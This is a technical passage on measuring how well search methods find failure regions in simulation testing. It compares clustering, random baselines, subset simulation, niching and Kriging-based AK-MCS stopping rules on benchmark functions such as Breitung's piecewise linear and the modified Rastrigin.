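On a mathematical benchmark, the evaluator can assign each failure to its region directly from the formula. For the four-branch function, the evaluator only has to check which of the four expressions is negative. Simulators have no such formula, so evaluators often group the failures with a clustering algorithm and count the groups. Some of these algorithms require the number of clusters in advance, which is what the tester wants to find out. Sorokin and colleagues criticize one published diversity measure for requiring this and note that nobody has shown how the chosen number affects its results.

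Mullins and colleagues avoid the problem by using DBSCAN, an algorithm that groups densely packed failures into clusters. The user chooses a radius and a minimum number of neighbors, and the number of clusters follows from the data. For the undersea study, Mullins scaled every parameter to run from 0 to 1 and set the radius to 0.2 and the minimum to 20.

Settings like these can cause DBSCAN to merge distinct failure regions or split a single one. It may merge two regions separated by a band of passing scenarios 0.15 wide, because the gap is narrower than the radius. Passing runs inside the gap would not prevent this, because the algorithm clusters only scenarios with the same outcome. If the search sampled a long, thin region in two patches 0.25 apart, DBSCAN will report two clusters.

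DBSCAN can miss small regions entirely. Suppose a search collects 200 failures from the 95/5 benchmark in proportion to their probability, so ten come from the smaller region. With a minimum of 20 points, DBSCAN discards those ten as noise. If it also splits the larger region in two, it reports two clusters on a benchmark that has two regions. An evaluator who compares only the counts will record full recall, although both clusters come from the larger region.

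A few extra runs can catch some of these mistakes. If every scenario on a straight line between two clusters fails, the clusters probably belong to one region. Passing scenarios on the line are weaker evidence that the regions are separate, because a curved path of failures might still connect them.

Some testers count cells instead of clusters. The report on the *SBFT Tool Competition 2023 Cyber Physical Systems Track*, a contest between programs that generate tests for a simulated self-driving car, describes each failure by four features, including how much the steering angle varies. Dividing each feature into ten intervals gives a map with 10,000 cells, and similar failures fall into the same or neighboring cells. The cells are fixed in advance, which avoids clustering errors. But one failure region can spread over many cells, and nobody knows how many of the 10,000 could contain a failure,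 so the count measures variety rather than recall.

### The score of a random search

Any sampler finds some regions by luck, so its recall needs a baseline. For random draws from the operating distribution, the chance that n draws hit region i at least once is

1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ

For 1,000 draws on the default four-branch function:

straight region: 1 − (1 − 0.00135)^1,000 = 0.741

curved region: 1 − (1 − 0.000879)^1,000 = 0.585

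average recall: (0.741 + 0.741 + 0.585 + 0.585)/4 = 0.663

all four regions: about 0.741² × 0.585² = 0.188

The last line treats the four hits as independent. They are not quite, since a draw that lands in one region can't also land in another, but the exact calculation agrees to within a tenth of a percentage point. Random sampling therefore finds two-thirds of the regions on average and all four in about 19 percent of trials. Both figures rise quickly with the evaluation budget:

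| Random draws | Average region recall | Trials that find all four |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 42% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 66% | 19% |
| 2,000 | 88% | 60% |
| 5,000 | 99% | 97% |

An adaptive sampler that reaches 88 percent average recall after 1,000 runs does as well as random sampling with about 1,000 more runs. After 5,000 runs, no method could do much better than random sampling.

The operating distribution is often a poor source of random scenarios for finding failure regions. A tester who cares about recall can instead draw uniformly from a box around the plausible scenarios. The default four-branch function has four separate failure regions in the box from −5 to 5, and together they fill 57 percent of it. If a failure anywhere in the box counts as a hit, 30 uniform draws find all four regions about 95 percent of the time. A method that needs 100 runs to find them would look excellent compared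 with draws from the operating distribution but poor compared with uniform draws, so a fair report gives both comparisons.

Some samplers fail this test. Sorokin and colleagues compared random search with NSGA-II, a widely used genetic algorithm, on an automated parking system and a classifier of handwritten digits. They tried three definitions of failure for each system, from lenient to strict. Measured by CID, random search covered the failures better than NSGA-II under all three definitions for the digit classifier and under one for the parking system, where the other two were ties. A version of NSGA-II that rewards diversity narrowed the gap by 52 percent on average. A second type of algorithm, modeled on swarms, also did no better than random search.

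In their explanation, these algorithms pursue several objectives at once, such as a short distance to a pedestrian and a high speed at that moment. They converge on the Pareto front, the set of scenarios where improving one objective would worsen another. The front has fewer dimensions than the failure region around it, so a search that converges on it leaves most of the region unsampled, however well it optimizes.

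### Repeated runs

Most searches involve chance, so a single run says little about a method. The 2013 competition on finding many optima, held at the IEEE Congress on Evolutionary Computation (CEC), ran every entry 50 times on each test function and summarized the results with two scores:

peak ratio = (optima found, added up over all runs) / (known optima × number of runs)

success rate = (runs that found every known optimum) / (number of runs)

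When failure regions replace optima, the peak ratio is the average region recall, and the success rate is the share of runs with full recall. These scores can differ widely. On a function with four regions, a method that misses one region in every run has an average recall of 75 percent and a success rate of zero. A method that finds every region in three-quarters of its runs and none in the rest scores 75 percent on both. The success rate is the more relevant score for a team that can run only one search. A team that plans to pool several searches also needs to know whether they all miss the same region, which neither score measures.

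The competition's rules need changes before they suit failure search. The optima that counted in the competition were all equally high, and an entry had to come within a set tolerance of that height. In failure search, any scenario with g at or below zero is a failure, even at the edge of its region. Entries used niching, which *Niching Importance Sampling for Multi-modal Rare-event Simulation* (Kinnear and DiazDelaO, 2026) describes as keeping samples near several optima at once. A niching method that keeps only the highest peaks could score perfectly in the competition and still discard a region where the system fails by a small margin.

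A success rate also applies only to the budget at which it was measured. Plotting recall against the number of runs shows whether a method is fast, thorough or both, and the area under that curve summarizes the plot as one number between 0 and 1. *TESTNAV* (2026) uses this area to evaluate its search through combinations of input disturbances, which scores 0.704, compared with 0.557 for a greedy search and 0.510 for a random one. The random result is close to the theoretical value of 0.5, because trying every combination once in random order finds the targets at a steady rate.

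*TESTNAV* uses the same family of algorithms that lost to random search in Sorokin and colleagues' experiments. The results probably differ because the two studies calculate recall with different denominators. *TESTNAV* measures the share of Pareto-optimal combinations that the search recovers, and these are the combinations such algorithms converge on. Sorokin and colleagues measured the share of all failures that the search recovers.

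The area under the curve gives more weight to finding regions early than to finding all of them. A method that finds three of four regions almost at once and never finds the last has an area of about 0.75. A method whose recall climbs steadily to 100 percent at 60 percent of the budget has an area of 0.70. The second method is better for a tester who needs every region, despite its lower score.

Finally, the number of repetitions limits how much any of these scores can support. Suppose a method finds every region in 50 runs out of 50. If its true success rate were s, the chance of such a perfect record would be s⁵⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the lowest rate that the record does not rule out at the 95 percent level (one-sided):

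s = 0.05^(1/50) = 0.942

So the perfect record over 50 runs supports a claimed success rate of about 94 percent, and the method could still miss a region in one run out of 17. A single miss lowers that rate to 91 percent. To support a claim of 99 percent, a method needs 299 successes in a row. That many runs are easy to do on a formula but usually too many for a simulator.

Comparing methods takes even more runs. If one method succeeds in 50 runs out of 50 and another in 47, two equally good methods would produce a gap at least that large in the first method's favor about 12 percent of the time. Average recall is also uncertain. For 1,000 random draws on the four-branch function, the mean over 50 trials has a standard error of 3.3 percentage points.

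These limits assume the runs are independent. A search with no randomness returns the same result every time, so 50 repetitions count as one. An evaluator can instead vary the search's starting samples, or shift and rotate the benchmark between runs.

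## Which test functions lead a search away from a failure region?

On the four-branch function, a search that follows falling scores away from the origin will reach a failure. On other benchmarks, the score near the origin falls fastest toward an improbable failure region and gives little sign of a more probable one elsewhere. Samplers that approach failure in stages rely on those early scores, so they can miss the region that holds nearly all the failure probability.

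### How a staged sampler works

Subset simulation, which Au and Beck introduced in 2001, is the best-known staged sampler. Breitung (2017), in *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation*, tests a version that works as follows:

1. Draw 500 scenarios from the operating distribution and score them.
2. Keep the 50 with the lowest scores. The highest score among these becomes the first threshold.
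3. Start a random walk from each of the 50. The walk proposes nearby scenarios, favors the more probable ones, and rejects any that score above the threshold. With ten scenarios from each walk, the search again has 500, all at or below the threshold.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the threshold reaches zero.

Each threshold reduces the remaining probability by a factor of ten. If the search passes four thresholds and 32 percent of the last 500 scenarios fail, the estimated failure probability is 0.1⁴ × 0.32 = 0.000032. The search takes about 2,300 evaluations, whereas plain Monte Carlo needs about three million to estimate the same probability with a relative standard error of 10 percent.

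Sequential importance sampling replaces the sharp threshold with a gradual one. It gives each scenario a weight of Φ(−g/σ) and reduces σ from stage to stage. The weights are similar for all scenarios when σ is large, but as σ approaches zero, only failures keep any weight. The improved cross-entropy method uses the same weights but no random walks. It fits a probability distribution, usually a mixture of several components, to the weighted scenarios and draws the next batch from it.

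All three methods assume that following low scores leads to the failures that matter. Vořechovský describes subset simulation as a random version of downhill optimization, which can get stuck in a local minimum. Repeating the search may not help if every run starts from the origin and keeps no record of earlier results.

### Losing regions by chance

A staged sampler can lose regions even when nothing misleads it. One of Breitung's test functions is

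g(x₁, x₂) = 15 − |x₁x₂|

The test function has four equally probable failure regions, one in each corner of the plane. In 50 runs of subset simulation, one run found a single region, 11 found two, 29 found three and nine found all four. Average region recall was therefore 73 percent, and the success rate was 18 percent.

The regions disappear because only 50 scenarios survive each stage, and the number that lie toward each corner varies by chance. Once a corner has no survivors, no walk starts there. Breitung notes that combining several runs would still underestimate the failure probability. But pooling the lists of failures works well for recall on this function. Each run has a 73 percent chance of finding any given region, so five runs would all miss it only about once in 700 attempts. Pooling helps much less when the score leads every run away from the same region.

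### The piecewise linear function

Breitung designed a second function to do exactly that. It has two independent standard normal inputs and takes the smaller of two scores:

g(x₁, x₂) = min(g₁, g₂), where

g₁ = 0.85 − 0.1x₁ if x₁ ≤ 3.5, and 4 − x₁ if x₁ > 3.5

g₂ = 2.3 − x₂ if x₂ ≤ 2, and 0.5 − 0.1x₂ if x₂ > 2

(Breitung's paper has a misprint in the last line, where one condition refers to the wrong input.)

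The first score reaches zero at x₁ = 4, so the main failure region has a probability of Φ(−4) = 0.0000317. The second reaches zero at x₂ = 5, and the region beyond it has a probability of Φ(−5) = 0.00000029. The second region is a decoy, with only 0.9 percent of the total failure probability.

Toward the main region, the score falls slowly until x₁ = 3.5 and then ten times as fast. Toward the decoy, it falls quickly until x₂ = 2 and then more slowly. A scenario with x₂ = 2 scores 0.3 or less although it is still far from failure, while a scenario with x₁ = 3.4 can score 0.51 although it is much closer.

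The effect on a staged sampler follows from the formula. The table shows the thresholds that an ideal subset simulation would set, and the share of the scenarios at or below each threshold that lie toward the main region:

| Threshold on g | Probability of scoring at or below it | Share toward the main region |
|---|---|---|
| 0.685 | 0.1 | 49% |
| 0.267 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 0.189 | 0.001 | 7% |
| 0.111 | 0.0001 | 50% |
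| 0 (failure) | 0.000032 | 99% |

At the second threshold, the search keeps 50 scenarios, and on average only 0.47 of them lie toward the main region. If the scenarios were independent, 62 percent of searches would keep none in that direction. The actual figure is probably higher, because scenarios from the same walk resemble one another. A search that keeps none will usually converge on the decoy and report a failure probability about 1/110 of the true value. Its region recall is 50 percent, but its probability-weighted recall is only 1 percent.

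### Same failures, different scores

A search can also go wrong because of how the team writes the performance function, even if the failures stay the same. Breitung considers a system that fails where x₁ is above 5 or x₂ is below −4. With the performance function min(5 − x₁, 4 + x₂), subset simulation finds the more probable region and correctly estimates the failure probability at about 0.0000317. Breitung then replaces 4 + x₂ with an S-shaped curve that crosses zero at the same point, so the same scenarios fail, but reports that the estimate drops to 0.00000029.

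The S-shaped curve as printed would lead the search to the right region, because it never exceeds 0.5 and so determines the score almost everywhere. But multiplying it by ten, which leaves the limit state in place, can produce the error that Breitung describes.

A change of units alone can cause the same problem. If 4 + x₂ is a distance in meters, expressing it in decimeters turns the score into min(5 − x₁, 10(4 + x₂)). The first 500 scenarios would then have only a 7 percent chance of including one that lies toward the more probable region and survives the first cut. The undersea vehicle's performance function has this weakness because the team has to choose how to scale the fuel margin relative to the distance.

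The operating distribution can mislead a search as well. In another of Breitung's examples, the score is

g(x₁, x₂) = 0.1(52 − 1.5x₁² − x₂²)

Near the origin, the test function falls faster as x₁ changes than as x₂ does. x₁ is standard normal, but x₂ follows a heavy-tailed Pareto distribution beyond 3.5, which makes extreme values far more common. Along the x₂ axis, failure begins at 7.2, and values that high have a probability of about 1.9 × 10⁻⁶. Along the x₁ axis, failure begins at ±5.9, with a combined probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁹. Subset simulation moves toward the x₁ failures, although they are hundreds of times less probable. Wave heights or currents with occasional extremes could mislead a search for a real vehicle's failures in the same way.

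### Hills, resonances and black swans

The piecewise linear function at least slopes downhill all the way from the origin to the main region. On the meatball function, which also comes from Breitung, a hill stands in the way:

g(x₁, x₂) = 30/(A² + 1) + 20/(B² + 1) − 5, where

A = 4(x₁ + 2)²/9 + x₂²/25

B = (x₁ − 2.5)²/4 + (x₂ − 0.5)²/25

The score has two peaks, about 26 near x₁ = −2 and about 15 near x₁ = 2.5. The origin lies in the dip between them, with a score of 8. A staged sampler moves out of the dip along the x₂ axis, in either direction, where the score falls steadily but failure begins only at a distance of about 5.5. The nearest failure is at x₁ = −4.26, beyond the higher peak, so a search has to pass through scenarios with much higher scores than its starting point to reach it. The failures around that point account for about 98 percent of the failure probability.

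Kinnear and DiazDelaO count four niches on this function, one in each direction. Under the strict definition, the function has only one failure region, because every scenario far enough from the origin fails and the failures surround the passing scenarios.

Kinnear and DiazDelaO also use a problem from mechanics, in which two connected masses of 2,000 kilograms vibrate on springs. A force pushes the second mass back and forth at 11 radians per second, and the system fails if the first mass moves 24 millimeters or more within 20 seconds. Only the two spring stiffnesses are uncertain. The failures form two disconnected sets, one roughly three times as probable as the other.

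Resonance probably explains the two sets. For two masses and two springs in a chain, the natural frequencies at average stiffness are about 7 and 18 radians per second, on either side of the driving frequency of 11. Stiffer springs raise the lower frequency toward 11, and softer springs reduce the higher one toward 11. If resonance is the cause, this oscillator has two distinct failure mechanisms that nobody deliberately built into the problem.

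In the "black swan" problem, from a 2014 textbook on subset simulation by Au and Wang, the samples move in the right direction but may not spread out enough to reach the failures, according to Breitung. For example, suppose the score falls as x₁ rises and does not depend on x₂, but the system fails only where x₁ is at least 3 and x₂ is at least 3.5. The search will correctly raise x₁, but the score does not guide it toward higher x₂. Only one scenario in 4,300 has x₂ that high by chance, so a stage of 500 scenarios has an 11 percent chance of containing a failure.

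Au and Wang suggest looking for a sudden bend in the curve of estimated probability against threshold. Breitung replies that this may help with the black swan, but that the other counterexamples require an understanding of the geometry that such curves generally can't provide.

### A hundred searches with each method

Kinnear and DiazDelaO compared sequential importance sampling, improved cross-entropy and their own niching method on the piecewise linear, meatball and oscillator functions. They ran each method 100 times on each function, with 2, 100 and 300 inputs. Each cell below gives the mean estimate in failures per million scenarios, the spread (the standard deviation divided by the mean) and the average number of evaluations.

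| Function (true or reference value) | Inputs | Sequential importance sampling | Cross-entropy | Niching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piecewise linear (32.0) | 2 | 41.6; 2.80; 12,500 | 29.2; 0.35; 20,900 | 30.5; 0.07; 1,440 |
| | 100 | 29.5; 2.31; 12,600 | 0.273; 0.24; 16,400 | 30.6; 0.10; 9,420 |
| | 300 | 28.3; 2.73; 12,500 | 0.299; 1.09; 33,700 | 30.7; 0.11; 24,400 |
| Meatball (11.2) | 2 | 8.01; 5.22; 14,700 | 11.0; 0.14; 31,400 | 10.9; 0.08; 2,620 |
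| | 100 | 8.49; 4.06; 15,200 | 1.66; 9.95; 60,000 | 10.9; 0.11; 18,000 |
| | 300 | 11.3; 3.50; 14,700 | 3.48; 9.93; 43,400 | 11.0; 0.09; 52,500 |
| Oscillator (24.8) | 2 | 21.5; 2.62; 10,000 | 18.7; 0.42; 39,400 | 23.8; 0.08; 1,860 |
| | 100 | 21.0; 3.10; 10,000 | 7.94; 0.06; 16,300 | 22.0; 0.12; 18,700 |
| | 300 | 23.8; 3.54; 10,100 | 6.92; 0.19; 46,400 | 22.0; 0.11; 46,600 |

Estimates from sequential importance sampling vary widely between searches, with a spread of 2 or more, even though their means look reasonable. On the piecewise linear function, the estimates fall into two groups, one from searches that found the main region and one from searches that did not. An engineer who runs only one search cannot tell which group its estimate belongs to.

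Cross-entropy does fairly well with two inputs. On the piecewise linear function, the mean and spread of its estimates are about what one would expect if one search in ten missed the main region. With 100 inputs, its mean estimate is 0.273 per million, within 5 percent of the decoy's probability of 0.287 per million. Kinnear and DiazDelaO confirm that it had difficulty reaching the main region in all 100 searches.

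The cross-entropy results on the meatball function are even more lopsided. The spread of 100 estimates can be at most about 10, and it gets that high only when one estimate accounts for almost the entire mean. With 100 inputs, one search must have produced an estimate of about 166 failures per million, some 15 times the true value, while the other 99 produced estimates near zero.

The oscillator result is the most worrying for a test team. With 100 inputs, the cross-entropy estimates have a spread of only 6 percent, but their mean is 68 percent too low, which suggests that nearly every search found only the smaller set of failures. A team that repeated the search a few times would see close agreement and might conclude that it had found everything. A wide spread is good evidence that some searches are missing a region, but the spread can be narrow when they all miss the same one.

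A poor choice of the number of mixture components does not explain these results, because Kinnear and DiazDelaO tried several numbers and reported the one that worked best. In a further test, on a three-input model of a vehicle's suspension, sequential importance sampling found no failures in 100 searches of about 16,500 evaluations each. It estimated the failure probability as zero, but the reference value is 1.32 per million.

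Niching gives consistent estimates throughout. On the piecewise linear function they are 4 to 5 percent too low, which is more than chance would explain but far too little for niching to have missed the main region. The decoy is so improbable that the estimates would be about the same whether or not niching found it, but in the search that Kinnear and DiazDelaO plot, niching found both regions. With two inputs, niching needs far fewer evaluations than the other methods, but with 300 it needs two to five times as many as sequential importance sampling.

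### Two inputs dressed up as 300

The versions with 100 and 300 inputs have exactly the same failure probability as the original functions. To turn two inputs into 100, Kinnear and DiazDelaO replace each original input with a scaled sum of 50 new ones:

z₁ = (x₁ + … + x₅₀)/√50

z₂ = (x₅₁ + … + x₁₀₀)/√50

The new performance function is g(z₁, z₂). A sum of 50 independent standard normal variables has a variance of 50, so dividing it by √50 gives another standard normal variable. Since z₁ and z₂ have the same distribution as the original inputs, the probability of every region stays the same, and no new regions appear. An evaluator can therefore enlarge the search space without recomputing the failure probabilities.

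The construction changes how a search moves through the space. Raising a single input by 1 raises z₁ by only 0.14. A search can bring z₁ to 4, where the main region of the piecewise linear function begins, by raising all 50 inputs by 0.57 each, so every input in a failing scenario may look ordinary on its own. Kinnear and DiazDelaO suggest that this change explains why sequential importance sampling had a better mean on the meatball function with 300 inputs than with two. The improvement could also be due to chance, since the standard error of that mean is 35 percent.

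In the raised functions, all 100 inputs act through two sums, and the score stays the same along the other 98 directions. A method that discovered the two sums could therefore reduce the problem to its original two dimensions. A real simulator with 100 influential inputs would lack this structure. In an undersea mission, for example, the start time, the current and the position of each obstacle can matter separately and in combination, and each additional obstacle may add a failure region.

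Kinnear and DiazDelaO describe the construction as a numerical device rather than a physical model. They also test a financial problem without this construction, in which many loans can default together. This problem has up to 252 inputs but only one important failure region, and all three methods estimate its failure probability well. Their study therefore includes no problem with both several important failure regions and many inputs that matter individually.

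### Remedies and their limits

Niching is meant to place a starting sample in every important region before the failure probability is estimated. It runs a series of small subset simulations, each with a single walk per stage. When a walk reaches a failure or gets stuck, the search stores that scenario and keeps later walks out of the surrounding niche. If new walks keep starting in areas already explored, the search adds increasing random noise to their starting points to push them outward. It then samples around each stored failure, fits a mixture distribution to the results and uses that to estimate the failure probability.

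A hill-valley test decides whether two scenarios belong to the same niche. The search runs the scenario halfway between them and treats the two as separate if the midpoint scores higher than both. On the piecewise linear function, the points (4, 0) and (0, 5) both score zero and their midpoint, (2, 2.5), scores 0.25, so the test correctly separates the main region from the decoy.

One midpoint is weak evidence of whether two failing scenarios belong to the same region. If a failure region is strongly curved, the midpoint between two of its scenarios may pass, and the test will count the region as two. If a small region lies close to a large one, the midpoint may fall inside the large one, and the search will treat the small region as already explored. Kinnear and DiazDelaO chose the simple test because more complex ones need more evaluations.

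Niching also caps the number of starting samples, at ten in all of their experiments. They acknowledge that if a problem has more important regions than the cap allows, the method will almost certainly underestimate the failure probability. A search can reach the cap even with fewer regions, because several samples may land in the same niche. In one search of the meatball function, niching used seven starting samples for four niches. A function such as the modified Rastrigin, whose failures lie in many scattered pockets, could easily exceed the cap.

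Kinnear and DiazDelaO recommend checking the effective number of niches, which the method calculates at the end, and raising the cap on niches if the two are close. But the effective number weights niches by probability. For the two regions of the piecewise linear function, it would be about 1.05 because the decoy contributes so little of the failure probability. A problem with one dominant region and a dozen rare ones would also have an effective number well below ten, so the check protects the probability estimate but not region recall.

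Another remedy is to divide the input space into boxes and fit a separate surrogate model in each, as in *Rare event estimation using stochastic spectral embedding* (Wagner, Marelli and colleagues, 2021). The search normally refines the box that adds the most uncertainty to the estimated failure probability. When that estimate has barely changed for three steps, the search refines the most probable box instead, even if the surrogate predicts no failures there.

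This works on the piecewise linear function. Most of the 50 searches underestimated the failure probability at first, as Breitung intended, but later returned to the main region. The median search needed 400 evaluations, less than a third as many as niching. The published estimate of the failure probability is 31.6 per million, which is closer to the value for the main region alone (31.7) than to the total (32.0), so it is not evidence that the search also mapped the decoy.

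Wagner and colleagues warn that their method may stop before it has found every region, and that a problem with many separate regions could take a large number of evaluations. The method also has a slight tendency to underestimate the failure probability. They suspect it sometimes cuts off an undiscovered part of a failure region and classifies it as safe.

A third approach improves the sampling distribution itself. In *Safe Cross-Entropy-Based Importance Sampling for Rare Event Simulations*, Gao and Karniadakis (2025) start with 20 mixture components and delete the redundant ones, so the user does not have to guess the right number. They draw the first batches from a heavy-tailed distribution, which places more scenarios far from the origin, and gradually switch to an ordinary one.

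They did not test it on Breitung's functions, but one of their problems shows a similar failure:

g(x₁, x₂) = min(z − 1 − x₂ + exp(−x₁²/10) + (x₁/5)⁴, z²/2 − x₁x₂)

One test function has three design points, all at distance z from the origin. With z = 4.5, ordinary cross-entropy with three components underestimated the failure probability by 24 percent, though its 50 estimates had a spread of only 7 percent. According to Gao and Karniadakis, the method missed one of the three groups of failures. With six components, the error rose to 31 percent. The new method reduced it to 8 percent, which is still more than chance would explain.

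Its advantage shrinks as the number of inputs grows. In high dimensions, nearly all the probability lies in a thin shell around the origin, so sampling farther out has little benefit. Gao and Karniadakis tested a function with two opposite failure regions and up to 20 inputs, using the same kind of scaled sum as the niching study. Deleting components can also lower recall, because a component that covers a rare region has little weight and may be deleted.

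Using several sampling distributions at once can also help. Helal and Elvira (2025), in *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability*, explain that a version of subset simulation with a single sampling distribution can settle on one failure region because it always moves toward its best sample. In their test on the three-design-point function with z = 3, a single distribution with 200 evaluations per stage had a typical error of 73 percent, while four distributions with 50 evaluations each per stage had a typical error of 16 percent.

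A search that ignores the size of the score can't be misled by its slope. The triangulation method of Gerasimov and Vořechovský uses only whether each scenario passed or failed, so rescaling a margin or changing its slope doesn't affect it. The method has difficulty with enclosed pockets of failures, and it works best with at most eight inputs. That limit would rule out the 100-input versions of these functions, but not an undersea mission with five scenario parameters.

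## Why do surrogate-based searches stop too early?

A search that uses a surrogate model can miss failure regions because it decides when to stop from the model's own predicted uncertainty, which can be small even where nobody has run a test. Staged samplers, by contrast, miss regions when the score leads them somewhere else.

### How AK-MCS chooses its runs

The best-known method of this kind comes from Echard, Gayton and Lemaire (2011), in *AK-MCS*. It combines Monte Carlo simulation with active Kriging. Kriging is another name for Gaussian-process regression, which fits a smooth surface through the completed runs and gives an uncertainty for every prediction. The method works as follows:

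1. Draw a large population of scenarios from the operating distribution without running them.
2. Run a few of them, typically a few tens, and fit the Gaussian process to their scores.
3. For every scenario x in the population, calculate the predicted score μ(x) and its standard deviation σ(x). The share of scenarios with μ(x) at or below zero is the current estimate of the failure probability.
4. Calculate U(x) = |μ(x)|/σ(x) for every scenario, and run the one with the lowest U.
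5. Refit the model and repeat steps 3 and 4 until U is at least 2 everywhere in the population.

U is the predicted distance from the limit state, measured in standard deviations. Suppose three untested scenarios have predicted scores of 0.3 ± 0.2, 2.0 ± 1.6 and −1.2 ± 0.4. Their U values are 1.5, 1.25 and 3. The search runs the second scenario next because it has the lowest U, although the first has a predicted score closer to zero.

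If the model's errors follow a normal distribution, the chance that it puts a scenario on the wrong side of the limit state is Φ(−U). Moustapha and colleagues point out that this is 2.28 percent at U = 2. They call the stopping rule extremely conservative because it requires a U of at least 2 for even the most doubtful scenario, and they cite several authors who relaxed it to save runs.

### Low uncertainty without tests

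The stopping rule is strict for scenarios near a boundary that the search has already found, but it can be too lenient in regions the search has not sampled. This is because σ, the surrogate's uncertainty estimate, depends on assumptions that the method fits to a few runs.

A Gaussian process treats the scores of nearby scenarios as correlated. A common choice sets the correlation between two scenarios a distance d apart to exp(−d²/(2ℓ²)). The method estimates the length ℓ from the runs, along with the mean β and standard deviation s of the scores. A long ℓ means the score changes slowly with distance.

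For example, take a problem with one input and two completed runs, at x = −1 and x = 1, that both scored 1. Let β = 2 and s = 2. The predictions for the untested scenario halfway between them are:

| Fitted length ℓ | Predicted score at x = 0 | Standard deviation | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.93 | 1.19 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 2.58 |

The runs are the same and the predicted scores are almost the same, but the search would test the gap with ℓ = 1 and skip it with ℓ = 2. If the true score drops below zero between the two runs, neither run shows it. If a search's early runs happen to fall on a smooth part of the performance function, the search may fit a long ℓ and apply it everywhere.

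At points far from every completed run, the predicted score returns to the fitted mean β, and its standard deviation returns to the fitted value s. If β is 5 and s is 2, then U is 2.5 throughout the unexplored space, so the search will refine the boundaries it has already found and then stop.

The expected feasibility function (EFF), an older alternative to U, handles this case better. It measures how far a score is expected to fall inside a band around the limit state:

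EFF(x) = E[max(ε − |Y|, 0)], with ε = 2σ(x)

Here Y is a normal variable with mean μ(x) and standard deviation σ(x). The search runs the scenario with the highest EFF and stops when no scenario's EFF exceeds 0.001. For a given U, EFF is proportional to σ, so it is higher where the model is less certain. In the unexplored space described above, EFF is about 0.39, so the search would continue. With σ = 2, it would stop only when U reached about 4.9.

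EFF's threshold has its own weakness because it depends on the units of g. Multiplying every score by ten also multiplies EFF by ten, so the same threshold becomes stricter.

### The islands of the modified Rastrigin function

Jaber, Chabridon and Mougeot (2026), in *AK-MCS-C²*, tested these rules on a function with many separate failure regions, the modified Rastrigin function:

g(x₁, x₂) = 10 − (x₁² − 5cos(2πx₁)) − (x₂² − 5cos(2πx₂))

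Both inputs are standard normal. The score is 20 at the origin, and the cosine terms lower it wherever both inputs lie halfway between whole numbers. This creates 24 islands of failure, centered near points such as (0.5, 0.5), (1.5, 0.5) and (2.5, 0.5) and their mirror images. Farther out, the failures merge into one region that surrounds everything else, making 25 regions in total. The four innermost islands have a radius of about 0.07. Each island has a probability of roughly 0.002 to 0.004, and together the islands hold about 86 percent of the total failure probability of 0.073.

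The study compares U and EFF with two versions of a new rule based on conformal prediction, which sets interval widths from the model's observed errors. The search leaves out each completed run in turn, predicts its score from the others, and divides the error by the predicted standard deviation. Large ratios widen the prediction intervals. A scenario is ambiguous if its interval contains zero, and the search runs the ambiguous scenario with the widest interval.

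The intervals also give a lower and an upper bound on the failure probability. The lower bound counts only scenarios whose whole interval is at or below zero, and the upper bound adds the ambiguous ones. The search stops when the bounds are within 0.001 of each other. (The paper's formulas swap the two bounds, which would make the search stop at once, but the results show that the software did not do this.)

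Every search started with 20 runs and chose the rest from a population of 10,000 scenarios. Jaber and colleagues repeated each search 50 times. They also used a six-input oscillator model whose failures form a single region. Each cell below gives the median error in the failure probability, the spread of the estimates (standard deviation divided by mean) and the median number of runs. The last row gives the spread that drawing a new population each time would cause, even if the search classified every scenario correctly.

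| Rule | Four-branch, p = 6/√2 | Four-branch, p = 3.5√2 | Modified Rastrigin | Oscillator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | −0.2%; 18.5%; 59 | −8.1%; 33.2%; 47 | −25.7%; 12.8%; 409 | −1.7%; 4.4%; 118 |
| EFF | +2.0%; 16.6%; 51 | −3.6%; 23.2%; 47 | +0.7%; 3.2%; 564 | +5.5%; 9.0%; 32 |
| Conformal, standard | +0.9%; 16.8%; 58 | −3.6%; 22.5%; 47 | +0.6%; 12.8%; 525 | −1.5%; 4.4%; 99 |
| Conformal, cautious | +0.9%; 16.7%; 66 | −5.8%; 23.6%; 53 | −0.3%; 10.8%; 541 | −1.5%; 4.4%; 105 |
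| Population noise | 15% | 21% | 3.6% | 5% |

On the modified Rastrigin function, the U rule's estimate of the failure probability rose slowly and ended at 0.054 after 409 runs. The other rules reached the reference value of 0.073 with 30 to 40 percent more runs. According to Jaber and colleagues, the predicted standard deviation drops sharply in areas already explored, so U passes the threshold while entire failure regions remain undiscovered.

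The study measures only the error in the failure probability, so we have to infer region recall. If missed islands explained the U rule's entire shortfall, the search would have missed between five and eleven of them, depending on which ones, for a recall of 56 to 80 percent. Recall would be higher if the search had found some islands but underestimated their size, and lower if the model had also labeled some passing scenarios as failures.

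On the modified Rastrigin function, the spread of EFF's estimates is no larger than the population noise, so almost every EFF search must have ended close to the right answer. The two conformal versions have equally good medians but three to four times as much spread as the noise explains, so some of their searches must have finished well away from the reference. One search in ten ending 40 percent too low would be enough to produce that spread. Jaber and colleagues conclude that the cautious version never failed to recover the reference, which is true of its median but probably not of every search.

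The same comparison suggests a problem with U on the original four-branch function, where its spread is 33 percent and the population noise is 21 percent. A few searches that missed a region could explain the difference.

EFF did worst on the oscillator, where it stopped after 32 runs with an estimate 5.5 percent too high. The score's units may explain the early stop. The oscillator's score is about 0.55 at average inputs, compared with 20 for the modified Rastrigin function, so the stopping threshold of 0.001 is much easier to meet.

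The small population also limits recall, whichever rule the search follows. In the original four-branch function, each straight region has a probability of 0.000233, so a population of 10,000 scenarios contains an average of only 2.3 from each. In nearly a fifth of repetitions, at least one of the two straight regions would have no scenarios in the population, so the search could not choose a run there.

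### What conformal coverage certifies

Jaber and colleagues report the coverage of the conformal intervals, which is the share of untested scenarios in the population whose true score falls inside the predicted interval. This measure is different from boundary coverage, and its target is 90 percent. On the modified Rastrigin function, interval coverage rose as the searches discovered the islands, mostly between the 100th and 200th added runs, then leveled off at 99.8 percent for the standard version and 96.9 percent for the cautious one.

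A search can miss a failure region even when coverage is high, because coverage is averaged over all scenarios and most of them pass. On the modified Rastrigin function, only 7.3 percent of the population fails, so the intervals could be wrong for every failing scenario and still cover nearly 93 percent of the population. On the original four-branch function, they could be wrong for every failing scenario and still cover 99.8 percent.

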